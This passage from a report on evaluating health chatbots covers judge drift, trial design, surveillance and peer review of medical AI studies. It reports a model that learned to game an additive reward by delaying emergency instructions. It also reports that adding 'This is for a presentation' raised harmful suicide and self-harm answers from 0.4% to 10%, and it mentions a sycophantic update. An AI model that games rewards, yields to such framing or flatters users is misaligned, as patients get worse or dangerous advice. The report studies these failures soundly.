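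The results also depend on what counts as a disclaimer. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025. Their paper, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), reports that 97% of the 908 responses indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional. The patients had undiagnosed symptoms and had not yet seen a doctor in person, so a referral was more often appropriate than in the other study. Even so, a model can stop stating that it isn't a doctor and still tell people to see one. Both teams used APIs, so neither would have seen a warning that a company displays beside the chat in its app.

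Sharma and colleagues provide good evidence that the models released in early 2025 rarely included an explicit disclaimer, but much weaker evidence that disclaimers have declined steadily since 2022.

### Interrupted time series

Researchers with measurements from only two dates can't tell whether a change began with an update or was already under way. In an interrupted time series, they measure the same outcome many times before and after a known event. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) write in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* that the design suits interventions that reach a whole population at a clearly defined time. Many chatbot updates fit this description, although some companies move users over in stages.

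The usual model is:

y_t = β0 + β1·t + β2·D_t + β3·(t − T)·D_t

Here y_t is the failure rate at time t, and T is the time of the update. D_t is 0 before the update and 1 after it. The other terms are:

- β0, the failure rate at the start of the series
- β1, the change per week before the update
- β2, the immediate jump at the update
- β3, the difference between the weekly change after the update and the weekly change before it

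Suppose a chatbot's failure rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. An update in week 10 adds 3 points at once, after which the rate falls by 0.1 points a week, so β3 is −0.2. In week 15, the old trend would have given 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.5%. The model gives 6.5 + 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 8.5%, so the estimated effect of the update in that week is 2 points.

Researchers need at least two measurements on each side of the update to estimate both slopes, as *The performance of interrupted time series designs* explains. In practice they need many more, because a line fits any two points perfectly and so doesn't show the random variation. They also have to allow for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring measurements to resemble each other. Lopez Bernal and colleagues add that researchers should decide beforehand whether they expect a jump, a change of slope or both, a step that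 many omit.

One useful check is to repeat the analysis with a false date for the event. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) examined whether scientists' writing changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. When the researchers used false dates in earlier years, they often found changes in the same direction, so the drift had started before ChatGPT. The change at the real date was still the largest in 19 of 20 comparisons.

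The Opus 5 episode shows why a long series of measurements before an event matters. The episode ended on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev was still testing Opus 5, and 11 of 12 measures of its answers differed significantly before and after that date. The answers had returned to their usual pattern, but a researcher with data from only the week before the release might have concluded that it had permanently changed the older model.

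### Frozen controls

A time series can also jump because the test has changed. The team may have hired stricter raters or written harder questions, or the LLM judge may have been updated by its maker. To help detect this, the team can test an unchanging model, called a frozen control, alongside the live system.

Suppose that failures on the live system rise from 6% to 10% after an update. Over the same period, failures on the control rise from 6% to 7%. The control has not changed, so its extra point must come from the test or from chance. The team subtracts it:

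effect of the update = (10% − 6%) − (7% − 6%) = 3 percentage points

Without the control, the team would have blamed the update for all 4 points.

Epidemiologists do the same with groups of people. *Impact of legislative reform on coercive measure use* compared child and adolescent psychiatric services in Stockholm with groups that the reform did not directly target, including young adults in the same region. Its regression has a second set of terms for the comparison groups, which let the researchers estimate how much more the level and slope changed in the targeted services.

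Changes in LLM judges are a serious problem for long studies. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in judges used to mark essays, and all five altered how severely the judge marked. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three judges score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than the older one. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score.

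A frozen control can correct for the Qwen shift if the judge has become equally lenient towards both systems. It can't correct the Mistral scores, because a judge that gives almost everything the same mark will miss a difference between the live system and the control. Subtracting the control's score also fails if the new judge has come to favour long answers and one system writes longer ones. Zhang and Yang recommend checking a new judge on a fixed set of items, with about 200 calls, before relying on its scores.

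Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a related safeguard. People label a fixed set of answers in advance, and the current judge keeps rescoring them. Because the answers and labels stay the same, a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels means the judge has changed. In Li's test, this method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs after a switch from one Gemini model to another. If the system and the judge change at about the same time, however, the method identifies only the judge as the source.

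The team can check whether new questions are harder by running them on a frozen model, but not by using stored answers, which cover only the old questions. The safest choice is a model with downloadable weights that the team runs itself, since a company may retire an API snapshot during the study. The frozen model should also start with a failure rate similar to the live system's, because otherwise the correction depends on how the team assumes harder questions affect each system. Suppose the live system starts at 6% and the frozen model rises from 12% to 14%. The team could subtract 2 points from the live system's rise, or it could assume that the harder questions raised both failure rates by one-sixth and subtract only 1 point.

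### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose that a team sends different, independent items in each period and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 10%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of items per period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.06)² ≈ 720

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise half as large would take roughly four times as many items.

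If the items are variants of the same cases, the team has to multiply the number of answers it needs by the design effect. With a design effect of 12, as for the emergency vignettes in the ChatGPT Health study, it would need about 8,600 answers per period, or 540 vignettes with 16 variants each.

With 720 items, the team could detect the rise on the live system but could not reliably distinguish it from the 1-point rise on the control. The 3-point difference between the two rises is smaller than the live system's rise, and its estimate depends on four uncertain percentages instead of two. Detecting this difference would take about 2,330 independent items per system in each period.

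The team can reduce these numbers by sending the same items both times. If 6% of items changed from a pass to a failure and 2% changed the other way, about 390 items would be enough to detect the 4-point rise.

### Surveillance after release

Drug regulators expect to learn more about a medicine after they approve it. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, and millions of people may later take the drug.

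Doctors, patients and manufacturers report a drug's suspected side effects to the regulator. Analysts look for harms that make up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. If 3% of reports about a new drug mention liver damage, compared with 1% of reports about all other drugs, the ratio is 3 and they may investigate. The ratio doesn't measure risk, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug without harm. Researchers then check health records, which show who took the drug and what happened to them. If the researchers confirm the harm, the regulator can add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

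The same approach would be harder with chatbots. A drug's active ingredient stays the same, so reports from different years can be combined. After a chatbot update, earlier reports may describe a system that no longer exists. Each report would need at least the date, the product and the full conversation, and usually only the company could tell which version had answered.

Surveillance also means checking the data repeatedly, which can produce false alarms. Li tested a common way of monitoring an LLM judge, which is to run an ordinary significance test each time a new score arrives. Although each test had a 5% error rate, repeated testing raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated data streams in which nothing had changed.

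Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bettor can't expect to gain money, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 is at most one in 20. The team can therefore check the results as often as it likes and report a change only when the stake has grown enough.

Hospitals have an older method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. If surgeons expect six complications a month and record eight, the chart rises by two. Several such months push it over a preset limit, even though no single month looks alarming. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) propose similar charts for how often clinicians disagree with an LLM judge. A rising chart would prompt an investigation, since the cause might be a change in the judge, the clinical system or the mix of patients.

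### Automated tests and how they wear out

Machine-learning researchers already have many of the tools for following a changing system. Once they have written a benchmark, a program can run it on every new release, score the answers and update a leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Researchers can also keep some items secret, as Hua and colleagues did with about half of CARE-Bench's test cases.

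Reusing the same questions makes comparisons easier but gradually weakens the test. Questions and answers from a public benchmark can end up in the text that companies use to train models, a problem called contamination. A model may then give the right answer to a familiar case without being able to handle a new one.

Repeating the ChatGPT Health test with the 960 original messages would allow the most direct comparison with January 2026, but those messages have been public since the study came out. A careful team would also write new emergencies of the same difficulty. If the chatbot handled the old asthma case well but failed the new cases, the team would have reason to suspect that it had learned the original test.

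A test can lose its value even if no question leaks. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a chatbot's hidden instructions on 200 secret questions, and every version has a true failure rate of 10%. If chance affects each version separately, the best version will typically fail on about 6% of the questions. This apparent improvement will disappear when users ask other questions.

Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that an LLM judge becomes part of the treatment once a team uses its scores to choose or train a system. In their example, a program that writes notes on medical appointments leaves out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the judge misses the omission. If the team keeps whichever version the judge scores highest, such omissions may persist or become more common while the scores improve.

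In one study, researchers trained a model with a reward that added up points for different parts of its advice. The model could delay the most important instruction, such as to call emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. On separate criteria written by physicians, its answers were less appropriate than those of the model without this training. The researchers did not measure harm to patients.

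Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a secret test set stops being independent once its results guide revisions, and that rotating the cases doesn't by itself fix this. They want developers to set the standard for acceptance in advance, then compare the old and new versions on cases not used in development, with assessors who don't know which version wrote each answer. For monitoring, they recommend both fixed cases, which can reveal a change in the judge, and fresh cases reviewed by clinicians, which show whether the judge still works on current patients.

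Their argument about independence is sound, and it also applies to human raters if a developer keeps revising a chatbot to please the same panel. The details are less certain, since the authors acknowledge that their specific requirements need testing and that several of their claims rest mainly on preprints.

### "AI epidemiology" and living platforms

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a standard record of what happens when professionals consult AI systems. Each record has eight fields: the task, the AI's conclusion, its reasons, the level of risk, separate scores for agreement with policy and with evidence, whether the professional overrode the advice, and what they chose instead. An LLM judge would supply the risk level and both scores. Institutions could then look for kinds of advice that often go wrong, and eventually link the records to outcomes for patients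 or clients.

Under the proposal, researchers would first establish that the scores are reliable, then test whether they give useful warnings, and finally see whether they predict outcomes. So far Tempest-Walters has published only a small demonstration. A judge twice scored the treatment plans that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists wrote for 19 invented rheumatology patients. Its scores were fairly consistent, with reliability coefficients of 0.83 for policy and 0.77 for evidence, where 1 would be perfect.

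Consistency does not make the scores correct. The judge gave GPT-4 a higher average score for evidence than it gave the specialists (2.11 against 1.95 out of 3), partly because it checked for support only in the official guideline, so specialists who relied on good evidence from elsewhere lost marks. Tempest-Walters acknowledges this, and describes the framework as analogous to epidemiology, not a form of it.

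A hospital could still use the records, especially to track how often its staff reject an AI's advice. But the framework requires a professional who can overrule the system, so it would not cover someone at home asking ChatGPT Health about an asthma attack.

In *Mindbench.ai*, Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2025) describe a public platform for comparing chatbots used for mental health support. They developed it with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US patients' and families' organisation. The platform combines product profiles, which cover matters such as privacy and model versions, with benchmarks that can run on a schedule. One benchmark compares models' ratings of possible replies to a suicidal person with experts' ratings.

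The paper introduces the platform, so it can't show whether the platform detects harmful updates over several years. The platform's design also illustrates the problem that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe. Dwyer and colleagues present it as an advantage that developers can train their models on the benchmark data. This could improve the models, but the platform would then need different questions to test whether they had improved.

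### Who pays and who can see the changes

Running the questions is affordable for a well-funded research group. Cen and colleagues spent $33,482 on their four-month study and used another $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. They had to leave out consumer chatbots, partly because the services limited messages and personalised answers using past conversations, so the team would have needed new accounts every day.

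Scoring by clinicians is harder to sustain. If a physician takes two minutes to read an answer, one round of 720 items on both a live system and a control takes 48 hours of physician time. Few research grants would pay for that every week, so long-running studies will probably need LLM judges, with clinicians checking a sample.

For medicines, the law makes manufacturers responsible for much of this work. Ruani (2025), in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, contrasts chatbots with regulated medicines and asks who will lead on safety standards. Regulation may not settle that question. Dwyer and colleagues note that most mental health apps are labelled wellness tools and so avoid regulation, and that many companies offering chatbot "therapy" avoid it in much the same way. Even for AI systems that count as medical devices, Abou Mrad and colleagues found no US guidance on what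 evidence a company needs when it uses an LLM judge to select an update.

The companies have the best data because they know when they changed a model, which users received it and what people asked before and after. Outsiders usually know only the announced release dates, and they can't see trials on a fraction of users or changes to hidden instructions. They also can't reliably keep a test secret, because every question they send to a closed model reaches the company's servers.

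Missing update dates are especially a problem for an interrupted time series, which needs the date of the change. Researchers can search the data for the date with the largest jump, but some date will have the largest jump even if the data contain only random variation. Vasilyev avoided this problem with Opus 5 by using the unusual days only for description and basing the significance tests on the public release date of Opus 5.5. Outsiders have no such date for an update that a company never announces.

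## Measuring effects on the people who use chatbots

Tracking a chatbot through every update shows researchers only how its answers change. Whether its users are better off also depends on what they type, how well they understand the reply and what they do next. A vignette study leaves out all three because the researchers write the message and judge the answer themselves.

### From answer to outcome

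A chatbot affects someone's health through several steps, and researchers need different studies to examine them.

| Step | Question | Suitable study |
|---|---|---|
| Message | What do people tell the chatbot? | Records of real conversations |
| Answer | Is the advice right for what they said? | Vignette study or benchmark |
| Decision | What do people conclude and do? | Randomised experiment with users |
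| Health | Do they fare better than they would have without it? | Randomised trial in real care, with follow-up |

Losses at each step compound. In an invented example, 60% of people with a certain emergency mention the symptom that matters, the chatbot tells 95% of those people to go to hospital, and 70% of the people who get that advice go. If nobody else goes, about 40% reach hospital (0.60 × 0.95 × 0.70). Raising the chatbot's score from 95% to 99% would add less than two percentage points to that figure, while getting 80% of people to mention the symptom would add about 13.

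In an ordinary consultation, the doctor's questions bring out the missing facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. In a vignette, the chatbot receives a history that someone has already taken.

### The Oxford trial

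*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers recruited 1,298 people online, chosen to resemble the UK adult population. Doctors wrote medical scenarios, including one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out and another about a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what condition might explain the symptoms and what the person should do, such as see a GP or go to hospital.

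The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026) reports these results:

| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

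The chatbot users were worse than the control group at identifying the condition, according to Rebecca Payne, a GP and co-author of the study, in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*. News reports often said that they did no better than the control group, which is right for the course of action. Most people in the control group used a search engine. Those people identified the condition more than 40% of the time, the senior author, Adam Mahdi, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

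Communication problems explain most of the gap in diagnosis, but not all the bad decisions about care. Even with the complete scenario, the models chose the wrong course of action 43.7% of the time, so a user who passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly would still often have made the wrong decision.

### Where the conversations broke down

The team read 30 of the conversations closely. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from users leaving out important information, according to *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. If that share comes from the 30 conversations, as seems likely, the true figure could be between a third and two-thirds. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion when the right answer was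 gallstones.

Other failures happened after the chatbot had given a good answer. Payne writes that the chatbots often mentioned the right diagnosis at some point, but participants did not always notice or remember it. A researcher who scored only the chatbot's text would have marked those conversations as successes.

In the best-known example, two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised emergency care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the newspaper that very small words make very big differences.

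The word "suddenly" matters a great deal to a doctor because a sudden onset is one of the main signs of such a bleed. The example therefore shows the effect of missing information as well as sensitivity to wording. GPT-4o still handled the case badly, since it should at least have asked how the headache began when told of a stiff neck and sensitivity to light.

OpenAI replied that it had retired the tested model and that its current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The tested models were state of the art in late 2024, more than a year before the paper appeared. More questions could well reduce the first kind of failure, but they would not obviously help people who overlook the right answer. OpenAI's figure also doesn't measure whether users make better decisions after being asked.

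The scenarios were also invented, as Ethan Goh of Stanford pointed out in the same report. Participants had a doctor's written summary to copy from, which real patients lack. But a real patient in pain knows where it hurts and has more reason to keep asking. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

### Why simulated users missed the problem

Testing with volunteers is slow and expensive, so machine-learning researchers often use a second language model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues also compared their results with this kind of test, and according to Nature Asia, the simulated interactions did not predict the difficulties people had.

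Studies outside medicine suggest why. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users wrote longer, more readable messages with fewer errors than real users did. They were also easier to satisfy and gave chatbots much more positive feedback. A simulated patient probably also reads the whole reply, so it is less likely to miss a diagnosis in the third paragraph.

More capable models are not necessarily more realistic when they play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found this by comparing 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, training a simulator on real users' messages made it more like them. Researchers would need to check such a simulator against real patients before relying on it in medicine.

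### What a comparison group adds

The Oxford trial would have been hard to interpret without its control group. A success rate of 34% might have meant that chatbots were harmful, or that the scenarios were difficult and the chatbots had helped a little. Because the trial assigned participants at random, the control group's results show roughly what the chatbot users would have achieved without a chatbot.

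The ChatGPT Health study reports an under-triage rate of 51.6% but doesn't compare it with what people would have done without the chatbot. If 70% of people with those symptoms would have put off going to hospital anyway, a chatbot that told half of all people with the symptoms to wait could still send more people to hospital than would otherwise have gone. If only 20% would have waited, the same chatbot would be dangerous. The 70% and 20% are invented, and a vignette study can't measure the real figure.

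The choice of comparator determines what a trial can show. McKinney and colleagues list three common comparisons: physicians against LLMs, physicians with and without an LLM, and LLMs alone against LLMs working with physicians. A hospital that plans to give its doctors a chatbot needs the second comparison. To test whether chatbots help people who can't get an appointment, a trial needs something closer to the Oxford comparison, in which the alternative is a search engine.

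Randomising users also captures how they adapt to a system. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that this adaptation can make a benchmark and a live A/B test rank two models differently. Suppose model A answers 90% of detailed messages correctly but only 40% of brief ones, while model B answers 80% and 60% correctly. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, B scores 70% and A scores 65%. If A's users learn to write more, and 80% of their messages become detailed, A's success rate rises to 80%. B's users have less reason to change, so B may stay at 70%.

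Randomisation does not make up for a poor outcome measure, as OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Trials of generative AI have become more common, but most are small. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found 73 trials published by early April 2026, with a median of 100 participants. Nearly a quarter of the reports used vignettes or standardised scenarios instead of real patients.

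*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials in real care, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, advises clinicians, and patients never see it. It uses GPT-4o to read the notes as the clinician types them and shows a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions.

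The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Fifty-two had the tool and 51 worked as usual. This is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises groups of patients, in this case all the patients one officer treated. Randomising individual patients would have been impractical because an officer could not forget the tool's advice before seeing the next person.

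Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not statistically significant.

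The raw percentages lean slightly against the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio leans in its favour, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the control group. If treatment failed more often there, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, as the regression did, is standard practice, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment warrants caution.

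The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. It could not rule out a smaller benefit. The abstract describes the tool as "safe", but the discussion states that the trial could not detect rare severe harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital.

Results at the earlier steps were better. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate treatment plan in the AI group (odds ratio 1.71, interval 1.25 to 2.34). However, they judged the plans from the clinical notes, and officers could copy the tool's suggestions into those notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care.

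Even trained users often did not act on good advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' choices unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier evaluation of nearly the same tool in the same clinics, had physicians rate the advice and the care. Agweyu and colleagues cite a study of 40,000 visits to those clinics that found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Fewer errors may eventually improve patients' health, but the trial did not detect an improvement within 14 days.

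### A trial in Chinese hospitals

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that asked patients about their symptoms before they saw a specialist and wrote a report for the doctor. At two hospitals in western China, 2,069 patients either used the chatbot alone, used it with help from staff, or went straight to the specialist.

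Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for the control group, a reduction of 28.7%. Doctors spent slightly longer reading the chatbot's reports beforehand, so they saved about 1.1 minutes per patient overall, or 24%. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time went up.

Patients also rated communication as easier, and doctors rated the coordination of care much higher (3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73). Both ratings call for some caution, because patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, and the control group's reports gave the doctor only the patient's age and sex. A nurse's short summary would have been a tougher comparison.

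None of the trial's main outcomes was a health outcome, so it can't show whether the shorter consultations missed anything. McKinney and colleagues explain that researchers can attribute a change in consultation time to the chatbot fairly easily, but outcomes that matter more to patients, such as death, have many other causes. The Kenyan team chose an outcome closer to health, and their result was uncertain even with over 9,000 patients.

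### Safety tests and 20,000 real conversations

A company can also study the conversations its users have already had. *Beyond Simulations* did this for Ash, the mental health chatbot, after putting it through four published safety tests. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

In one test, Ash's model gave harmful answers to 0.4% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, 8.4% of those about eating disorders and 9.9% of those about substance use. When the researchers added "This is for a presentation" to the prompts, the rate for suicide and self-harm rose to 10.0%.

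The researchers sampled 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. An LLM judge checked each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash has a separate risk detector that displays a crisis banner, and clinicians read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the detector had missed.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
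| Judge flagged a possible risk | 576 | 224 |
| Ash's detector had caught it | 300 | 156 |
| Clinicians read the conversation | 276 | 68 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts. They make up 0.015% of all conversations, or 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged. Clinicians found no risk in 264 of those 800, and excluding these raises the rate to at least 0.56%. The rate is 3.8% among the 80 confirmed cases that the detector had missed, where the user depended on the chatbot's own reply.

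These rates can't be compared directly with the test results. Every test prompt was about a dangerous subject, while most real conversations were not. The tests also used Ash's model without the detector. They counted harmful answers, whereas the audit of real conversations counted missing crisis resources, so a reply that gave a hotline number and some bad advice would have passed the audit.

Clinicians also read only 344 of the 20,000 conversations. The judge passed 19,200, and if it missed a risk in one in 200 of those, there would be 96 more cases, which is more than the 80 that clinicians confirmed. The authors acknowledge that their failure rate is a lower bound. The number of flags needed for a conversation to count also rose, from one in four readings in September to three in December, so the perfect December result may partly reflect a less sensitive search.

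The remedy is to have clinicians read a random sample of the conversations that the judge passed. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) included such a check in its study of all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of a German chatbot about Parkinson's disease.

The Ash conversations contained things that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. For example, one user had devised a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in this code, the detector missed it, but the chatbot recognised it and offered crisis resources.

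Even a complete log doesn't show whether someone called the hotline, felt better or came to harm after the conversation ended. Someone who leaves in the middle of a conversation may have found help or given up. A single conversation can also mislead by leaving out help the user received at other times. In one of the three failures, the user had received crisis resources a week earlier and got them again three days later. To learn what happened to people, researchers would have to contact them afterwards, as the Kenyan team did, or, with their consent, link their conversations to health records.

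### When the chatbot changes during a trial

A trial takes months, so the company may update the model before the trial ends. Researchers can keep updates out of the trial by pinning a version, as Tao and colleagues did when they froze their chatbot before enrolling patients. Everyone in the chatbot group then gets the same treatment, so the trial estimates the effect of that version. But that version may no longer exist by the time the results are published.

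*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes the same problem in schools and points out that some parts of a product change more slowly than others. The model used in the Chinese trial will soon be out of date, but the idea of collecting a patient's history before the consultation won't be, so the trial is better evidence for that idea than for any particular later model.

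The other option is to let the company update the chatbot as usual. The trial then measures the effect of access to a service, including any changes the company makes to it. Suppose the first version prevents two treatment failures per 100 patients, and its replacement, installed halfway through the trial, causes one extra per 100. The average measured benefit would be 0.5 failures prevented per 100 patients, an effect that neither version had.

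Because the control group is treated over the same months, the researchers can still compare the groups fairly both before and after the update, but with less precision. If half of the patients come before the update, the standard error for the difference between the two versions' effects is twice that for the overall effect. Estimating that difference as precisely as the overall effect would take four times as many patients.

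Either way, the researchers have to record which version they used and whether it changed. Agweyu and colleagues name their model as the "May 2025 release" of GPT-4o, but they enrolled their first patients on 22 April 2025. Either the model changed early in the trial or the date is wrong, perhaps a slip for May 2024, when GPT-4o first came out. They sensibly call their result a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. Ko and colleagues found that only 23% of the reports they reviewed fully described the version, including whether it changed during the trial.

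### Adaptive and platform trials

In an adaptive trial, researchers change some features as results come in, under rules they set beforehand. They might stop a treatment that is doing badly or assign more patients to one that is doing well. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) propose also letting the AI keep learning during the trial. They treat the model, its users and the way it is updated as one intervention, and judge it by outcomes such as patients' health.

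This suits a hospital that wants to know whether its whole programme works. The precedent is weaker than Rosenthal and colleagues suggest, because the older adaptive trials changed how patients were assigned but kept the drugs the same. If the treatment changes continually, a good average result is weak evidence about the version patients will get next month. Rosenthal and colleagues also accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits for fully autonomous systems. A chatbot that advises people at home is close to fully autonomous.

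A platform trial tests several treatments within one organisation. It keeps each treatment fixed but lets researchers add new ones. Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira (2026), in *Adaptive platform trials*, explain the appeal with the example of an intensive care doctor who has several questions about the same patients. Separate trials would take years, duplicate one another's work and compete for participants.

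In a chatbot trial, researchers could add each new version as a new group and close the groups for versions that have been retired or have done badly. All the versions could share a control group, as long as researchers compared each one with control patients from the same period. Otherwise a version added in winter might look worse because more people were ill then. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, recommend drawing on such designs for AI that predicts patients' risks, though they consider their framework insufficient by itself for language models.

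The company would have to keep each version available until its group was complete, and patients would have to join quickly. The Kenyan trial needed 12 weeks to enrol about 4,800 patients per group, and two more weeks to follow up the last of them. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default within 65 days. A platform trial of every ChatGPT release, with treatment failure as the outcome, would therefore fall behind even with 16 busy clinics. An experiment like the Oxford one, which recruits online and records decisions straight away, would be much more likely to keep up.

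## Peer review, reporting guidelines and open replication

Before a medical journal publishes a chatbot study, its editors send the manuscript to a few outside specialists, who usually work unpaid and anonymously. These reviewers list the problems they find and advise the editors on whether to publish. The authors revise the manuscript and answer each point in a letter, and the editors may then ask for another round.

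Many journals keep peer review exchanges private, but *Nature Medicine* published them for the ChatGPT Health study. The *Peer Review File* contains comments from three reviewers over two rounds and the team's replies.

### What the reviewers asked for

Most of the scrutiny came from Reviewer 3, who raised 22 of the 26 points the team numbered in its first reply. Reviewer 1 raised three, and also checked the analysis code and reported that it worked. Reviewer 2 raised one, called the analysis sound and praised the team for testing the product "just days after its release".

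| Objection | What the team did |
|---|---|
| The manuscript gave no figure for agreement between the physicians | Reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 |
| Only four of the clear vignettes were emergencies | Published the number at each level of urgency and tested four textbook emergencies (128 responses) |
| The crisis-banner finding came from a single vignette | Wrote five more scenarios, for a total of 224 responses |
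| OpenAI may not have meant the product for emergencies | Presented the study as a stress test |
| Real users do not have to choose a letter from A to D | Kept the format and listed it as a limitation |
| The title implied a finding about consumer AI in general | Changed the title |
| The 16 variants made the test look larger than it was | Agreed, and pointed to a sentence about statistical power |

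Two of these requests produced new evidence, and one of them overturned the team's original explanation of the missing crisis banners.

Reviewer 3 also found that the manuscript had wrongly used a 21% fall in diagnostic accuracy as evidence about anchoring, because the cited study had tested a wider range of distractions, including disruptive behaviour by patients. While answering another of this reviewer's points, the team corrected its abstract to state that the relative's remark had a significant effect only in edge cases.

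The manuscript's title changed twice. It was originally "The jagged edge of ChatGPT Health: Under-triage in consumer-facing artificial intelligence". The team dropped the first half, and Reviewer 1 then objected that the second half still claimed too much for a study of one product. The published title names the product and the kind of test, but not the result.

### What stayed in the paper

Reviewer 3 raised the objection to the forced letters described earlier, but added that the team could mention the format as a limitation if it did not collect free-text answers. The team took that option. It collected 288 new responses to meet the reviewers' other requests, so resending the 64 emergency messages without the forced letter would have been a smaller job, although physicians would have had to grade the answers.

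The 51.6% emergency under-triage rate also stayed in the paper. In the second round of review, Reviewer 3 pointed out that the rate came from two conditions and that, with the textbook cases included, the chatbot seemed to do better in emergencies than the paper suggested. The team agreed and added that the failures were concentrated in conditions where urgency depends on how the illness develops. But in the sentence before that addition, they kept the claim that ChatGPT Health "under-triages 51.6% of emergencies". A reader who remembers only the number will take it as a rate for emergencies in general.

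Reviewer 1 objected that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled real messages from consumers. In response, the team added a passage to the paper saying that the error rates "likely constitute a lower bound on real-world performance". This was a stronger claim than the team made in its letter, where it said that both the direction and the size of any difference would need direct testing.

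The team was also more candid about the 960 responses in its letter than in the paper. It told Reviewer 3 that they were not 960 independent clinical scenarios, but the sentence it pointed to in the paper gives a different limitation, that the design had little power to detect small demographic effects.

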